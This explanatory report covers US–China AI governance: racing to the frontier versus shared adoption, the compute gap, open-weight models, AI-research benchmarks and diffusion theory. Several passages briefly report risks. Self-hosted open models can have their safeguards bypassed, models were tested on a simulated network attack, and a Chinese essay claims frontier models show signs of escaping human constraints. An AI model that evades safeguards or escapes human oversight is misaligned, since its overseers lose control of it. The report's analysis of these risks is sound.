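# Shared AI adoption as a basis for international AI governance and US–China cooperation

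## Frontier, adoption and where the two countries stand

International AI governance is the set of agreements, standards and institutions through which states manage AI when its effects cross borders. It depends heavily on the United States and China, which have the most advanced AI industries. Most discussion of the two countries describes a race to the frontier. The frontier is the most capable AI models at a given time and the work of building them. In such a race, each side tries to build the most capable AI first because it expects the leader to gain a lasting advantage. President Donald Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation that leads on the technology "wins", ABC News reported in *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), shortly before he was due to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

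A rival idea is the shared-adoption model of governance, in which competing powers take wide, safe use of AI as a common goal and make rules and institutions to serve it. Adoption is the actual use of AI by firms, public services and people, and diffusion is the spread of that use through an economy or between countries. The two countries already differ in emphasis. ABC News reported that American companies are chasing the frontier with advanced chips and a fast-growing stock of data centres, while China is pursuing wide global adoption of cheaper models that anyone can download. The contrast is only partial, since Chinese laboratories also try to build the best model they can and Washington also wants other countries to use American products.

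### Training a model and running it

An AI model of the kind discussed here is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set these numbers through training, in which a program feeds the model huge quantities of text, images and practice problems, repeatedly measuring how far its outputs are from the target and adjusting the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Running the finished model for a user, called inference, doesn't change the parameters. The model uses them to compute an answer to the user's question, one fragment of text (a "token") at a time.

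Training a model and running it for users, known as inference, both need compute, meaning chips and data centres. A developer pays for training before the model has any customers, and that cost is the same however many people use it, while the cost of inference grows with every question users ask.

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and training and serving its users, who numbered about a billion. In 2024 the larger share had gone to research and training, and most of that went on experiments rather than final training runs. OpenAI's data centres drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for some 1.5 million American homes. Many of the same chips can be used to train models or serve users. This complicates any agreement about adoption, because a data centre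 that a country builds to serve its hospitals and schools could also help to train its next frontier model.

### Open-weight and closed models

The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on servers it controls and sells access. It can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or refuse a whole country, as Anthropic and OpenAI do when they restrict access in China. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, and nobody can recall them afterwards. Anyone with enough compute can then run or modify the model. Users pay for the computing but usually owe the developer nothing.

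Safety features are weaker protection in this second case. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 and noted that users who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist prompts designed to trick the model. A joint congressional report published in November by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use was difficult to track.

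The leading open-weight AI models now come largely from China. In *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), an April review by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, the top three came from the Chinese companies Moonshot AI, Xiaomi and DeepSeek. They were close to the best closed models at the time. Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models lagged closed ones by an average of four months in the first part of 2026. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America needed more open models of its own to counter China.

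### What "leading in AI" can mean

Suppose a hospital network in Indonesia wants a model to draft discharge letters and flag clashes between prescriptions. In the summer of 2026 it downloads GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, and runs it on its own servers so that patient records stay on site. CAISI judged the model's overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so the hospitals are using a model about six months behind the best.

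Which country leads depends on the measure. The United States has the best model, and Indonesia's download of the Chinese model doesn't change that. The download slightly raises Indonesia's use of AI, but not that of the United States or China. It also means China supplies one more country, though perhaps only with the model, since an American company supplied the hardware if the servers hold Nvidia chips.

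The six-month lag probably does the hospitals little harm. A model that could draft a sound letter six months ago still can, and connecting it to the records system and teaching staff when to distrust it may well take longer than six months. The lag matters more when the hospitals face an opponent, such as an attacker who uses a newer model to break into their network.

Both governments care about who supplies the world's AI. The House Homeland Security Committee called open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to expand global dependence. This is a rival's interpretation of Chinese motives, but American officials have described a similar ambition for their own country. *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* (Werbach, 2025) quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who described his objective as "maximizing tokens inferenced by American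 models running on American hardware" around the world. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American focus on frontier models could be losing ground to cheaper, open models.

China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates. But revenue is a poor measure of influence for open-weight models, because users such as the Indonesian hospitals in the example would add nothing to it.

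### How far behind the best Chinese models are

At the end of 2026, American companies make the strongest public models. The Chinese business site Huxiu reported in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis index as of December 8. The index combines many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, ranked twelfth with 47.

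The gap between the best American and best Chinese scores on Artificial Analysis's test was 4 points in January and grew to 18 within the year, partly because the test changed. The new version gives 60% of the weight to unpublished questions and 55% to complex tasks in which the model works as an agent, and Chinese models did worse on it. The rest of the increase seems real. After the new version was introduced, the gap grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by seven points and the best Chinese score by one. Chinese models are also no longer reliably cheaper. Huxiu reported an average cost of $5.08 per task for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.4, which scored 42, against $1.01 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 57.

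The gap looks steadier when measured in time. Epoch AI found that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States and that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. In late November, Ahmed (2026) wrote in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach up to nine months. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate for the end of the year, and the autumn's results favour the upper half of that range.

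Some published estimates of the gap are much smaller. Fortune (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that in March the top American model led the top Chinese one by only 2.7% on Arena. In October the state-run newspaper China Daily, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), put the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. Arena scores come from people who compare two answers and vote for the better one. The percentage gap between scores means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. The March lead was 39 points on a scale where 400 points correspond to ten-to-one odds, so the American model would win about 56% of votes against the Chinese one. A typical user would therefore barely notice the difference on ordinary questions.

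American models were clearly ahead of Chinese ones on hard technical work. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test by the British and American government institutes in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Moonshot's Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, although CAISI had matched its cyber skills to those of an American model only four months older. When the frontier moves fast, a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in what a model can do.

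China has more strong AI laboratories below the frontier than the United States. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three frontier champions in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong laboratories in China. Rules for the frontier would therefore need to bind only a handful of American companies, while rules for widely used models would have to reach that large and changing group of Chinese laboratories.

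### How the two countries' compute compares

The American lead is much wider in compute. Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power that has entered service since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made in China. China's share is lower when measured by ownership, with Chinese companies holding just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, which excludes smuggled chips. Neither Chinese share includes the foreign-owned chips that Chinese firms rent in other countries.

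Smuggling adds a lot of uncertainty to estimates of China's computing power. Epoch AI estimated that between 290,000 and 1.6 million "H100-equivalents", a unit based on one widely used Nvidia chip, were smuggled into China through 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the compute in China, which implies a national total of around two million. If the middle estimates are right, OpenAI alone, which was using about 1.7 million at the end of 2025, had nearly as much computing power as all of China.

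China's domestic chip production will not soon close the gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has computing capacity equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is 7% of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, in part because US export controls limit Huawei's access to advanced memory and manufacturing. Epoch AI also found that the amount of new AI capacity sold worldwide is doubling every nine months, so China's share can shrink even while its stock of chips grows.

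China has a seventh of the United States' compute, yet its best models are only six to nine months behind. One explanation is copying. The House Homeland Security Committee argued that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, while Beijing accuses Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to build a monopoly. Another explanation is that a country's total compute does not show how much any one laboratory has, because most AI compute probably does not go to frontier developers, as Epoch AI noted in May. Total compute is likely a better guide to how much AI a country can run for its people than to how good its best model is. If so, the chip shortage could hold back Chinese adoption at least as much as Chinese research.

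### What international governance can consist of

States have several tools for managing a dangerous or valuable technology together, and they ask very different things of the participants.

Shared standards require the least from governments, which agree on how to test a product and accept each other's results. Werbach thinks this is possible in AI because the United States already develops evaluation methods through its standards institute and China assesses public chatbots before licensing them. A common test would let the Indonesian hospitals compare a Chinese model with an American one.

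Under a notification agreement, a government promises to warn others when something goes wrong. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, for example, states adopted a convention on early notice of nuclear accidents. The equivalent for AI would be an agreed channel through which one government can warn the other of a serious AI incident.

The International Atomic Energy Agency sends independent inspectors to nuclear sites to confirm that material stays in civilian use. AI would be harder to inspect, because chips look the same from outside whatever they are computing, and model weights are files that anyone with access can copy.

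Limits are promises not to do something or to stay below some quantity. In late 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Werbach doubts that either country would go much further where AI has military or intelligence value, as it does in cyberattacks.

Aid attracts countries by giving those that join equipment, training or access. In its *Global AI Governance Action Plan* of July 2025, China offers support to developing countries and favours a system of rules under the United Nations, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AI's Great Power Paradox*. The American plan of the same month, titled *Winning the Race*, was aimed mainly at allies.

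A company that breaks a national law faces courts and police, but no comparable authority can enforce these tools against the United States or China. The UN Security Council can order sanctions, but both countries can veto them. An agreement between them therefore lasts only while each prefers keeping it to seeing it collapse and can tell whether the other is cheating. These conditions matter most for limits, where a secret breach could bring a large advantage, and much less for standards, which companies may follow simply because customers ask for them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that a formal agreement "may be near impossible" and that Trump and Xi could begin by acknowledging that AI poses risks to both countries.

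The question is whether the United States and China could build common rules around the wide, safe use of AI while still competing to make the best model. The answer depends on how much of a country's power comes from using AI rather than inventing it first, and on whether rules about use can address dangers that arise inside a laboratory before a model has any users.

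## The argument for racing to the frontier

If the first country to build the most capable AI gained a lasting advantage over every other, common rules about use would matter little, and any rule that slowed the leader would be dangerous. That conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The most capable AI will give its owner a decisive economic or military advantage.
2. A small lead in AI can become permanent, above all if AI speeds up AI research.
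3. The rival is racing too.
4. Restraint would therefore hand the rival the lead.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a detailed recent defence of this argument, sketches two futures. In one, Washington tightens its chip controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Chinese laboratories use loopholes to stay almost level, and authoritarian governments use the best models for automated repression. Anthropic competes with the laboratories it wants to restrict, so it has a commercial stake in the outcome. It rejects the popular idea that one side will eventually win the race, and expects a continuing contest for advantage.

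### What the best model is worth

Anthropic's military case rests on the expectation that when a model becomes able to find software flaws or coordinate a drone swarm, the government that controls it will deploy that ability within weeks. The company also expects frontier models to speed up research in chips, biotechnology and materials, so that a lead in AI would extend to other technologies. Its main example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government would have had first use of it against American infrastructure.

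Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputed this timetable in *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, an issue of his ChinAI newsletter. He has studied more than ten general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use, and found that they spread slowly through economies and armies. Electricity, for example, took decades to transform armies, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. Ding concedes that AI could spread faster if it starts to improve itself. But he points to an OpenAI experiment in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up "AI slop", and an army would have far more reorganising to do than they did.

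Anthropic's case is strongest for cyberattacks, because an attacker can use a new model without reorganising an economy first. Even there, the advantage may not last, because defenders can use new models too. With access to Mythos Preview, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025, and attackers can't exploit a flaw once users have installed the fix. A lead of a few months can therefore matter a great deal in one field without being decisive overall. A decisive economic advantage would require firms and public services to use the technology widely, which is the subject of diffusion theory.

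### Whether a small lead can last

The idea of a permanent lead rests on a feedback loop in which AI helps to improve AI. In the 1960s, the British mathematician Jack Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for a machine that keeps improving itself and soon surpasses human intelligence. Developers now call the process recursive self-improvement. Chow (2026) reports in *China races against US for AI's holy grail* that proponents expect the first country or company to achieve it to gain an unassailable lead. Anthropic describes a more gradual version, in which more compute lets a laboratory run more experiments, and these produce better algorithms that get more out of the same compute. As models take over more of the research, each generation helps to build the next.

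*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured one part of that research, which is how well a model chooses experiments and draws conclusions from the results. It uses eight new tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The model being tested describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and returns the results, which the first model uses to choose the next experiment. Each attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time. The study also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked under the same limits with the same coding model. The best human attempt on each task was the standard for comparison.

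The score is the chip time the best expert needs to reach a result divided by the chip time the model needs, so a model that takes 20 hours to match an expert's 40-hour result scores 2. The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. The best score doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

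Those numbers are good evidence that AI can now do some of the work of AI research better than experienced people. They come with several limits:

- The acceleration appears only in chip time. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared final results and ignored how long each took, the models' scores had doubled every 14.6 months across the whole period.
- None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a newly invented component. The human submissions didn't either, so this doesn't separate the models from the experts, but it does mean the test has yet to capture the kind of idea that changes a field.
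- The tasks supplied a quick and reliable score, which frontier research rarely does. Without it, two models did about half as well on four of the tasks, though four tasks are too few to be confident about the size of the drop.
- Someone else had already chosen the problem, and choosing problems is a large part of research.

The results imply that the same national lead gives a larger advantage when the frontier moves faster. Suppose Chinese models trail in this skill by seven months, as they have on average in overall capability. American models would then get about 1.4 times as much out of each hour of experiments if scores double every 14 months, and about five times as much if scores double every three months. This advantage multiplies whatever compute a country has, and the United States has far more than China.

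But in this example the Chinese models are still only seven months behind. The lead becomes permanent only if the delay keeps growing, and TasteVal can't test that because it measures finished models, not how much they speed up work on their successors. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their doubling time into an existing forecasting model, its estimated chance of runaway progress from better research judgement alone rose from 51% to 88%. Its median date for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all fields, moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts, because the calculation assumes that the trend continues and that small tasks on one chip resemble research at a frontier laboratory.

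The leader would also have to keep its discoveries to itself. According to Anthropic, Chinese laboratories have stayed close by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and "distilling" American models, which means collecting a model's answers on a large scale and training another model to imitate them. The 12-to-24-month lead Anthropic describes depends on the United States closing those channels.

The lead so far appears to have persisted without compounding, because the delay at the end of 2026 is still within its range since 2023. Rankings have moved in both directions. Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, cited the fourth place of Moonshot's Kimi K3 among 189 models in the Artificial Analysis tests as evidence of a narrowing gap, but by December the best Chinese model was twelfth. If AI research does start to compound, the first clear sign would be a delay that grows from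 one generation of models to the next. A single autumn of wider gaps in scores is too short to establish that.

### Whether China is racing

Several Chinese technology executives describe the same goal as their American rivals. In 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called artificial general intelligence (AGI) inevitable and said superintelligence would follow, according to NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence*. AGI usually means AI that matches people at most mental tasks. In March 2026 Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's model development, told a state-backed forum that "self-evolution" would be the biggest trend in AI over the next year, Chow reported. In September researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies published a plan for self-improving AI, according to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026).

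Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, has gone furthest. Its founder, Tang Jie, told employees in July that the company would put AGI research ahead of short-term sales, according to TechNode's *Zhipu AI founder outlines Touch High plan for AGI research* (2026). His four priorities included "fully self-training" and safety governance. Two days earlier, Z.ai had placed new shares worth HK$31.4 billion (about US$4 billion), and it plans to spend the money by the end of 2027, according to Zimubang's (字母榜) *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026). Li's *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI, but Z.ai founder warns of limits* (2026) reported that by November Tang was calling recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI, while warning that it would create new risks for human oversight.

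The Chinese government's plans have a different emphasis. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* notes that the AI+ Initiative, China's main national AI strategy, doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence and concentrates on using AI in industry, boosting the economy and coping with an ageing population. The five-year plan published in March 2026 includes only a pledge to "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer also found no concerted move to bring the country's compute under central control, which a serious state-led attempt to build AGI would require. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argued in The Wire China in 2025 that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted AGI was near, and that the real race was among American companies.

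The spending fits that account, though less closely than it did. Transformer noted that Z.ai had raised roughly $2 billion in its funding rounds and stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But Z.ai's July share sale brought in about twice as much as everything it had raised before. American companies are still spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Some Chinese commentators see no reason to match them. Di Dongsheng, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects America's "AI bubble" to burst.

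Chinese executives may also mean something more modest by the same words. Zhang Peng, Z.ai's chief executive, said in 2025 that superintelligence was too vague a concept to date precisely and that by 2030 AI might surpass people only in some respects (Reuters, *Partial superintelligence by 2030?*, 2025). Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, has called the contest a "long-term game" (Deng, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*, 2026). The blogger jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but don't yet take superintelligence seriously (*Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

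On November 16, 2026, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay that suggests the Chinese government's interest in AI extends beyond applications. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, Qing Yuan (青原, 2026) wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan added that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

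The concern had been building for months. In July, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily, according to Xinhua's *从千里马之喻看人工智能发展与治理的辩证之道* (2026). MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes his call to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur". A national safety framework also warned that AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

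The *Qiushi* essay is weak evidence about whether Beijing is racing. Qing Yuan asked for safety red lines and human control but did not call for slower development. The essay criticises unnamed countries for repeated export controls and recommends that cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and disaster relief. Some readers may also take it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. A government that believes in an intelligence explosion also has reason both to fear one and to want to control the first.

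Some Chinese AI companies are therefore trying to reach AGI, but the published evidence doesn't show a state drive to get there first. Beijing could be hiding one, but such a drive would need a large share of the country's scarce chips, and Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of an investment on that scale in 2025. The companies' efforts show that some in China are racing, but don't support the claim that the Chinese government will do whatever it takes to win.

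### How the race story entered US policy

American fears of losing to China date from 2017, when China's State Council set the goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer's history of the idea, the source for much of what follows. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that American restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies pull ahead.

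Defence contractors made a similar argument for spending. The Pentagon's request for AI funds grew from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir and Scale AI, which had pressed for more funding, won large contracts in this period, including a $249 million deal for Scale in 2022. A national commission led by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, called in 2021 for more research money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed broad chip controls in October 2022. After ChatGPT appeared the following month, some administration officials came to believe that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes an Axios account that in private they spoke of little except keeping China from reaching AGI first.

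The same idea became an argument against regulation. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries. IBM's representative asked for rules on specific uses of AI rather than on the technology itself. A shared-adoption agreement would also focus on use, so it might suit a company that wants no limits on development. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that a California bill requiring safety tests on powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the Trump administration mentioned China more than 30 times and cited the rivalry in support of every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data.

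Under Trump, "race" took on a second meaning. Several of his advisers doubted that AGI was near, and David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Nvidia used this definition to argue for selling more chips abroad, while Anthropic used the contest with China to argue for selling fewer. A government therefore can't choose between these policies on the basis of the race alone.

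*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the technology industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside information and an interest in confrontation exaggerated foreign threats. The comparison is a good reason to check the industry's claims, but it does not make them false. A chipmaker can profit from fear of China while China is catching up, and Transformer accepts that some advocates of the race sincerely believe in it. Chinese accounts call for the same caution. Tang had just raised billions when he set out his plans for AGI. Tsinghua CISS's *Beyond the AI race*, an opinion article from a Beijing university, presents China as seeking broad access to AI instead of supremacy, a description that suits a country trying to win partners abroad. Budgets, chips and models are better evidence than either side's account of its aims.

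### What restraint would cost

How much a country would lose by holding back depends on the kind of restraint. If the United States stopped frontier work for a year while China continued, the current US lead of six to nine months would probably disappear. A safety test that delays a release by three weeks would reduce that lead by perhaps a tenth. Advocates of racing often treat the two as the same, as the campaign against the California testing bill did.

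In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that dropping safety oversight will bring security through dominance in AI. He accepts national security as the goal but argues that deregulation fails to serve it, because the policy makes sense only if technical leads last, rules slow innovation, and the extra speed makes a country safer overall.

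Abiri's evidence on whether leads last is out of date. He cites a gap between American and Chinese models that shrank from nine percent to two percent in 13 months, but such percentages are a poor guide to capability, and the American lead has since widened. Any particular model's advantage expires within months, but the United States has stayed ahead by producing new models. His claim that good rules can speed up innovation is also hard to judge for AI, since much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation.

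Abiri is more convincing on why racing can make countries less secure. In the near term, he expects countries that abandon disclosure rules and legal liability to face more cyberattacks and machine-made disinformation. In the medium term, models could help small groups make biological weapons, while governments weaken the DNA-order screening and model testing that might stop them. In the long term, competitors hurrying towards AGI could release systems that nobody can control. Each of these dangers can reach whichever country moved fastest. His argument doesn't rule out trying to lead, though, because a government could keep these protections and still fund frontier research.

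Anthropic agrees that a close race encourages companies to release models with too little testing, but concludes that the United States should widen its lead so that American laboratories can be careful and Washington can negotiate from strength. In ChinAI, Ding replies that a large lead doesn't necessarily produce safer AI and that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety. Much depends on whether the United States can build a lead far longer than the average so far. Such a lead could give laboratories time to be much more cautious, but if the United States can't achieve it, it will have adopted the policies of a race and still have a close competitor.

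Even a wide lead over China wouldn't remove the pressure American companies put on one another. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. An American company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers to an American rival long before it loses them to a Chinese one. Domestic rules that bind all the American companies could ease that pressure while shortening the national lead only by the delay they impose.

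Racing can also change the rival's behaviour. Samm Sacks was in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance. Transformer reported that a Chinese participant at one meeting said the plan made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. If those people lose the argument in Beijing, China will race harder, partly because Washington acted on the belief that it was racing. Joint restraint would avoid that problem, and even Anthropic called in June 2026 for "the option" of a temporary global pause, according to Chow. Such an offer is worth making only if each government has good reason to expect the other to keep its side.

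## The argument that adoption decides national power

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding, who disputed Anthropic's timetable for military use, uses history to argue that a general-purpose technology shifts power towards the country that spreads it most widely through its economy, even if another country invented it. That would weaken one reason for racing to build the best model, which is the belief that inventing a technology makes a country powerful. In *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), reviewers examine the argument and Ding replies.

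### How use turns into power

Ding argues against "leading sector" theories, in which a country rises by dominating a few new industries and keeping the profits of invention for itself. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses in most industries and works well with other inventions. Most of the gain therefore appears in the businesses that use it, which far outnumber those that make it.

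The gain from a new technology arrives late because users have to change how they work. A factory owner who replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor gained only a little. Giving each machine its own motor helped more, because the owner could then arrange the machines in the order of the work. This often required a new building, new machines and retrained staff. Electric motors did not supply half the power in American factories until about 1920, nearly four decades after the first power stations opened.

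Some countries get through this stage faster than others, which Ding mainly attributes to "skill infrastructure", the schools and training systems that teach large numbers of ordinary engineers to apply a technology. Examples include night lectures at mechanics' institutes in Britain during the First Industrial Revolution and computer science degrees in the United States in the late twentieth century. A small group of brilliant scientists can't replace this broad training. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools, interchangeable parts and basic chemical processes across many industries. Higher productivity across the economy then gives a government more to spend, including on its armed forces.

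### The case of Japan

Japan is the closest of Ding's cases to today's rivalry. In the 1980s Japanese companies dominated consumer electronics and other fast-growing industries, and leading-sector theory implied that Japan would overtake the United States as the leading economy, but it never did. Computers spread faster and more widely through the American economy, helped by a large supply of software engineers, while in Japan they did too little to change service industries. Even in the United States the benefit took years to appear. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the productivity boom came only in the 1990s. The reviewers Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen consider the case strong support for Ding because leading-sector theory predicted an outcome that did not happen.

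David Kang, another reviewer, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up with America. He put its population at about a third of America's, so it would have needed three times the American output per person to match the US economy. He also blamed Japanese governments for avoiding economic reform. Japan's economy grew by only 0.97% a year between 1990 and 2019, which Kang finds more revealing than any difference in the spread of technology.

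Ding replied that Japan had about half the American population, and that power depends on efficiency as well as size. He wrote that in the early 1990s Japan's output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%. Those figures probably rest on different exchange rates, because half as many people each producing 85% as much would make an economy only about 43% as large. On that basis, Kang is right that Japan could hardly have overtaken the United States in total size, however well it used computers. The case still supports the narrower claim that leading several new industries did not bring Japan the productivity growth that wide use of computers brought the United States. Kang's point about reform is harder to separate from Ding's theory, since companies that resist reorganising also get little out of computers.

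The theory is also easier to apply in hindsight. Daniel Drezner objects that governments can't be sure in advance which technologies will prove general-purpose, and that few politicians plan for a payoff decades away. Wei and Solingen add that Ding tends to identify institutions as good because diffusion followed. Ding accepts that he has not specified exactly which arrangements work, though he points to research that uses patents to measure how many fields a technology touches. Drezner's doubt about identifying general-purpose technologies has less force for AI at the end of 2026, when businesses already use it for customer service, forecasting, coding and quality control, but it is still unclear how long the payoff will take.

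Ding judged the United States better placed than China to spread AI, because it has more software engineering skill across its economy and its businesses have adopted earlier digital technology more fully. He thinks American policymakers are too concerned with stopping inventions from leaking to China, and calls it self-destructive to turn away Chinese students who add to the American supply of AI engineers.

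### A worked example

Suppose that countries A and B would each produce 100 units of output a year without AI. A's model raises output by 10% wherever businesses use it effectively, and B's slightly weaker model raises it by 9%. Businesses use AI effectively in 20% of A's economy and 60% of B's. These numbers are invented, but they show how quality and use combine:

gain = size of economy × share with effective use × improvement where used

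A gains 100 × 0.20 × 0.10 = 2.0 units. B has the worse model but gains 100 × 0.60 × 0.09 = 5.4 units, 2.7 times as much.

| Case | A's gain | B's gain |
|---|---|---|
| As stated | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| A's model raises output by 27% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| A's effective use rises to 54% | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| B's economy is only 65% as large as A's | 2.0 | 3.5 |

A's model would have to raise output by more than 27%, three times as much as B's, to reverse the result by quality alone. The required ratio is B's share of use divided by A's. The last row uses the size of China's economy relative to America's, which Ding puts at about 65%. In that case A's model would have to raise output by about 17.6%, a little under twice as much as B's.

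The formula assumes that a somewhat weaker model gives a somewhat smaller benefit. That is reasonable for drafting letters or checking invoices, but it does not hold if only A's model can do a job, or if the two models are working against each other, as in a cyberattack. The word "effectively" also matters, because a company that buys a subscription its staff rarely open would add almost nothing to either country's total.

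### How much American businesses use AI

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is a good measure of how many American businesses use AI at all, though no official statistic measures effective use. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) explains that the bureau surveys 200,000 businesses every two weeks, from a panel of 1.2 million, and asks whether they used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* reproduces the results, in which the share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 25.0% at the start of November 2026.

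The bureau has changed its question twice. Before November 2025, it asked only about AI in producing goods or services, and about 10% of businesses said yes. Since October 19, 2026, because of an executive order, it has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI" and explained that this was formerly called AI. The share answering yes fell only from 24.6% to 24.2% with the second change, so the new term doesn't seem to have confused many people.

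Willison calculated from the Census data that 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees use AI, compared with between 21% and 24% of those with fewer than 50. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is more relevant to Ding's question because large firms generally contribute more to national output than small ones.

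Other surveys give far higher numbers because they count different things:

- The Ramp AI Index stood at 55.9% in September 2026, according to Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*. It measures the share of American businesses on Ramp's spending platform that paid for an AI product that month. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) notes that this misses free tools and AI features inside other software.
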